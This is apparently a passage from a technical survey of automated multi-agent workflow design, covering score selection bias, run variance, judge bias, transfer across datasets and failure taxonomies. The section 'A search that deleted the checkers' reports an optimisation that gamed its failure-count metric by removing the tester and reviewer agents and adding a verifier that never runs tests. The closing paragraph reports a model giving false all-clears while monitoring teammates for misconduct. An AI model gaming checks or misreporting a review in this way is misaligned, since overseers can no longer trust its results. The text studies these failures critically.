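When a search picks the highest-scoring of many workflows, that score tends to overstate the workflow's accuracy, even if each measurement is unbiased. Suppose a search tests 20 workflows on 32 validation questions, and all of them would answer 50 percent of such questions correctly in the long run. Each score has a standard error of √(0.5 × 0.5 / 32), or 8.8 points. If the scores were independent, the highest of the 20 would be about 1.87 standard errors above the average, so the winner would look about 16 points better than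 it is.

The true bias is smaller because all the candidates answer the same questions. An easy set of questions raises every score together, which doesn't help one candidate beat another. If the scores have a correlation of ρ, the bias is multiplied by √(1 − ρ). A correlation of 0.75 would halve the bias to about 8 points, and using four times as many questions would halve it again.

Luck in the scores can make the search miss the best workflow, though if all the candidates are equally good, it only makes the winner's score misleading. For example, if one workflow had a true accuracy of 55 percent and the other 19 had 50 percent, the best one would come first only about one time in eight with independent scores, and about one time in four with a correlation of 0.75.

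Luck can also make a search appear to progress. If all 20 candidates were equally accurate and their scores were independent, the best score among the first five would be about 10 points above their true accuracy, and the best among all 20 would be about 16 points above it. A chart of the best score so far would rise by about 6 points between the fifth candidate and the last, even though the later workflows were no better than the earlier ones.

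The score of each new candidate is more informative about whether the search learns from its archive. If it does, later designs should score better on average, and the early peaks that Jwalapuram and colleagues found in ADAS's validation scores are evidence against that. A single early peak is weak evidence, though, because the best of 30 equally good candidates would appear in the first ten rounds a third of the time.

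A simple remedy is to retest the top few workflows on a second, separate set of validation questions and use those results to choose among them. The final test questions should not influence the choice, although they did in the original ADAS experiments on visual puzzles.

### How much do repeated runs differ?

Jwalapuram and colleagues ran most systems three times. The table shows the reported spread around the average score, in percentage points:

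| System | GPQA Diamond, GPT-OSS-120B | GPQA Diamond, GPT-5 | BrowseComp-Plus, GPT-4o | BrowseComp-Plus, GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One answer | 0.0 | 2.4 | 2.5 | 1.0 |
| Vote over five answers | 4.5 | 1.0 | 2.6 | 0.6 |
| AFlow | 5.6 | 1.5 | 1.8 | 1.5 |
| ADAS | 3.6 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 0.2 |
| MAS-Zero | 1.7 | 0.5 | 7.2 | 6.7 |

Teams were not consistently more erratic than a single agent. MAS-Zero varied a lot on BrowseComp-Plus, perhaps because it designs a new workflow for every question, but it was very stable on GPQA Diamond. Three runs are also too few to measure a spread precisely. (For GPT-4o on HLE-Maths, the spread of all six automatic systems exactly equals their average score, which is probably a copying error.)

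For AFlow and ADAS, the spread across runs includes variation from the search only if each run started a new search. Rerunning one finished workflow on the test questions shows how much its answers vary, but not whether a second search would have found an equally good workflow, which matters more to someone who plans to run the search once.

### When a model is the judge

MAS-Zero's verifier chooses among nine answers. The first four come from standard methods, and the last five come from MAS-Zero's design rounds. Jwalapuram and colleagues found that, with GPT-4o, the verifier chose the first answer more than 45 percent of the time. It chose one of the five designed workflows' answers less than 15 percent of the time, while random selection would choose one 56 percent of the time. With GPT-5, the verifier chose more evenly among the first four answers but also rarely chose a later one.

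Jwalapuram and colleagues attribute the verifier's tendency to choose the first answer to a bias toward early entries. That is plausible, but there are other possible explanations. The first answer always comes from the same method, a single line of reasoning, and later answers may be worse. Several answers may also agree, in which case choosing the first does no harm. MAS-Zero also falls back on the first answer if the verifier fails, for example because the text is too long. Shuffling the nine answers before the verifier reads them would separate the effect of position from that of quality.

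Whatever the cause, the design rounds had little influence on the final answer. The verifier discarded most of the work that makes MAS-Zero expensive.

Judge bias is more serious when the scores also guide a search, as they do in HALO. Suppose workflow A is right 70 percent of the time and workflow B 65 percent, but B writes longer answers. If the judge gives long answers an extra 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1, A might average 0.70 and B 0.75. The search would keep B and then try edits that make its answers even longer. Scoring each workflow ten times would average out random errors but leave the bias in place.

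When a search uses answer keys, its errors come mostly from having too few questions, so adding questions fixes them. A search that relies on a judge needs at least a small set of labelled questions to test whether higher judge scores go with more correct answers.

### Does a workflow work on other questions?

*Automated Design of Agentic Systems* (ADAS) reports that its designs transfer well to other subjects and models. AFlow's workflows also keep some of their benefit when another model runs them.

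Moving to another dataset is a harder test. In an experiment by So, Jang and Kim (2026), in *Superficial Success vs. Internal Breakdown*, AFlow searched on 100 questions from each of six datasets, and each resulting workflow then answered test questions from all six. A seventh search used a mixture of the datasets, with the same total number of questions. The table gives accuracy in percent with the open model GPT-OSS-20B, averaged over three runs. The middle column is calculated from the published scores:

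| Test questions | Workflow from the same dataset | Average of the five workflows from other datasets | Workflow from the mixture |
|---|---|---|---|
| CaseHOLD (court decisions) | 61.7 | 51.5 | 62.2 |
| COM² (detective puzzles) | 40.8 | 38.8 | 40.6 |
| MuSiQue (combining facts) | 48.1 | 45.1 | 52.1 |
| SciBench (university science) | 33.0 | 37.8 | 39.0 |
| TheoremQA (mathematics) | 59.8 | 60.8 | 65.9 |
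| StrategyQA (yes-or-no questions) | 73.8 | 60.5 | 73.5 |
| *Average* | *52.9* | *49.1* | *55.6* |

On average, moving a workflow to another dataset lowered its score by 3.8 points, with most of the loss on the legal and yes-or-no questions. On university science, all five workflows from other datasets beat the one that AFlow had found for science. AFlow had apparently failed to find a good workflow for science, since poor transfer can't explain that result. With so few questions, luck in selecting a workflow could easily cause such a failure.

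With a second model, Qwen3-30B, the average loss from transfer was only 0.6 points. Workflows found by searching on the mixture scored 5.8 points below the specialized workflows on this model, so it is too early to recommend searching on a mixture, even though it looked like an easy remedy.

So and colleagues also tested AgentDropout, which starts with a densely connected team and removes agents and connections. Its workflow for legal questions averaged 55.8 percent on five other datasets, only half a point below the 56.3 percent averaged by workflows made for those datasets. The researchers describe a fall from 63.5 percent on legal questions to 55.8 percent, but this compares scores on different tests, some of which are harder.

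AgentDropout failed badly in one case. The team trained on yes-or-no questions scored 0.6 percent on the legal questions and 0.1 percent on the science questions because it couldn't produce answers in the right format. In one log, the final agent answered "True" to a multiple-choice question. This team accounts for almost two thirds of the accuracy that AgentDropout lost in transfer. A quick test on a few new questions would reveal such a failure.

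The agents' roles transferred much worse across datasets than their connections did. Accuracy fell by an average of 13.0 points when So and colleagues replaced only a team's roles with those from another dataset, and by 1.2 points when they replaced only its connections. Roles contain the instructions about the subject and the answer format, so this result fits the earlier evidence that prompts matter more than how the agents are arranged.

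A team can also get the right answer when its agents don't work together as planned. In one example, an agent told to extract legal text tried to do a physics calculation, and another ignored its input and solved the problem again. So and colleagues call this "illusory coordination" and propose measuring it by how closely agents follow their roles and how much they use one another's messages. Neither measure's correlation with accuracy exceeded 0.13 on any dataset. Coordination may matter little on these questions, or the measures, which rely largely on text similarity, may not capture it well.

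### What goes wrong inside a team?

Crashes are the easiest failures to handle, because a search can score a broken program zero. Runs that finish normally but give a wrong answer are harder, and they are common according to *MAESTRO* (2026), a test suite for multi-agent systems.

To classify such failures, Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, developed MAST, the Multi-Agent System Failure Taxonomy. They derived it from 150 execution logs and then used it to label more than 1,600 logs from seven agent frameworks. It has 14 types of failure in three groups:

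| Group | Types of failure |
|---|---|
| System design | Disobeying the task; disobeying the role; repeating steps; losing the conversation history; not knowing when to stop |
| Misalignment between agents | Restarting the conversation; not asking for clarification; drifting off the task; withholding information; ignoring another agent's input; acting against one's own reasoning |
| Verification | Stopping too early; checking too little or not at all; checking incorrectly |

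Human experts who applied these labels agreed with a Cohen's kappa of 0.88. Kappa corrects for agreement by chance:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e),

where p_o is the observed agreement and p_e is the agreement expected from chance. It is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Reading 1,600 logs by hand would take too long, so Cemri and colleagues also built an automatic annotator from a language model. According to *Ask Your Advisor* (2026), it matched the experts' labels 94 percent of the time, with a kappa of 0.77. These two figures imply that chance alone would produce about 74 percent agreement, because most types of failure are absent from most logs.

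That is good agreement, but it doesn't establish why a run failed. *MAESTRO* reports that several model judges disagreed about the causes of failures even with the same inputs and definitions. One log can also contain several types of failure, some of which may be harmless.

*Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026) compares failed and successful runs. Incorrect checking best distinguished the two. It appeared in 66 percent of failed runs and 14 percent of successful ones with Gemini 3 Flash, and in 94 and 50 percent with GPT-OSS-120B. Part of this gap exists by definition, because an agent that approves a wrong answer has checked it incorrectly. Other agents may have caused the original error.

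Failure counts are also hard to compare between designs. *Ask Your Advisor* points out that several types of misalignment can occur only if agents communicate. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) adds that three MAST failure types, including lost history and repeated steps, don't arise when each agent keeps a separate context. A design can therefore have fewer MAST failures simply because it has fewer opportunities for them.

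### A search that deleted the checkers

In December 2025, Cemri, Pan and colleagues, in *Automating Algorithm Discovery*, used MAST to guide an automatic redesign of a software team. The team had a coder, a tester and a reviewer. A program called OpenEvolve edited the team's code, ran the new version, and had the MAST annotator count the failures. The score was

1 / (1 + number of failures).

The original team had 38 failures over six tasks, or 6.3 per task, for a score of 0.136. After 46 rounds, the score reached 0.50, which corresponds to one failure per task. Cemri and colleagues describe this as a sevenfold reduction in failures.

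Some of the changes were sensible. The new prompts told the coder to write only code and the reviewer not to rewrite it. The team also gained a fourth member, a verifier that checks the syntax of the program and its tests before giving a verdict of "pass" or "fail".

However, the printed verifier only checks that the code is valid Python, that tests exist, and that they mention a function in the program. It never runs the tests, so a chess program with the wrong rules could pass. The annotator might then count fewer verification failures even though the program is no better. The score also has no term for whether the software works, and the search used the same six tasks throughout. The sevenfold reduction is therefore weak evidence that the team became more reliable, though it is good evidence that the search reduced the annotator's count.

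This weakness showed in a separate run, where Cemri and colleagues let the search change which agents were on the team. The search removed the tester and the reviewer and left two coders. The score again reached about 0.5, because a team without checkers can't make checking errors, but the resulting code performed worse.

In the second part of *Automating Algorithm Discovery*, Kadakia, Cemri and colleagues saw the same behaviour in early runs on Olympiad mathematics. They then locked the verifier so that the search couldn't remove it, and compared two kinds of feedback. One search received only a right-or-wrong result for each answer, and the other also received the MAST labels. Both searches used 20 problems. On 100 new problems, the team from the search with MAST labels scored 33 percent and the other team scored 25 percent.

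The 8-point lead is about 1.3 standard errors, so chance could explain it. Extra computation may also have helped, since the search with MAST labels expanded the team from three agents to seven. One of the new agents solved each problem again from scratch.

Locking the verifier closes one loophole, but the printed scoring rule can still rank a wrong answer above a right one. The rule multiplies the earlier score by 1.2 if the answer is correct and subtracts a small penalty for large teams. A wrong answer with no recorded failures would score 1.0, while a right answer with one failure would score 0.6. However, the annotator is told whether the answer is right, so it will probably find some failure in most wrong runs. A safer rule would rank workflows by accuracy first and use failure counts only to break near-ties or suggest the next edit.

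### Who checks the whole result?

Dividing a task can leave no agent responsible for the result as a whole. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) compared one agent with a team of a manager and eight coders, all on the same Claude model. The agents' main task was to build a program that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95 percent of cases and cost no more than $1,000 per patient. It couldn't do both, so the agents had to choose how to balance safety against cost.

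The teams' programs caught fewer cases. The gap was 59 percentage points with Mythos Preview, the strongest model, and about 35 points with Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, but only 1 to 5 points with two weaker models. On a second task, a news recommender that had to limit misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points. So a stronger model doesn't reliably narrow the gap.

Teams were less likely to test the complete program, notice that it missed sick patients, and try to fix it. These three behaviours statistically explained 84 percent of the average gap on the sepsis task. This may be an overestimate because the model that labelled the behaviours was given each run's outcome beforehand, although it had to support its labels with quotations. The link was much weaker for the recommender.

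Having agents review one another's work didn't reliably help, even when their instructions emphasized safety, and neither did a group chat. In the best remedy, the manager wrote safety requirements for the whole system, and one coder was responsible for meeting them and could change any part of the program. This brought the sepsis teams back to the single agent's level and closed most of the gap on the recommender.

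These were hand-built teams, but workers in HALO and HierFlow also receive one subtask each. A workflow search could include an agent that tests the complete result and can change any part of it. The search would tend to keep that agent only if the score penalizes the failures the agent catches.

Checking may also become less reliable as teams grow. In *Measuring AI Agents as Teammates with Collaborative Intelligence* (2026), a model had to review its teammates' logs for misconduct. With sixteen teammates, Argon gave a false all-clear in 6 percent of runs, while two other models, Astra and Sol, checked all sixteen logs every time.
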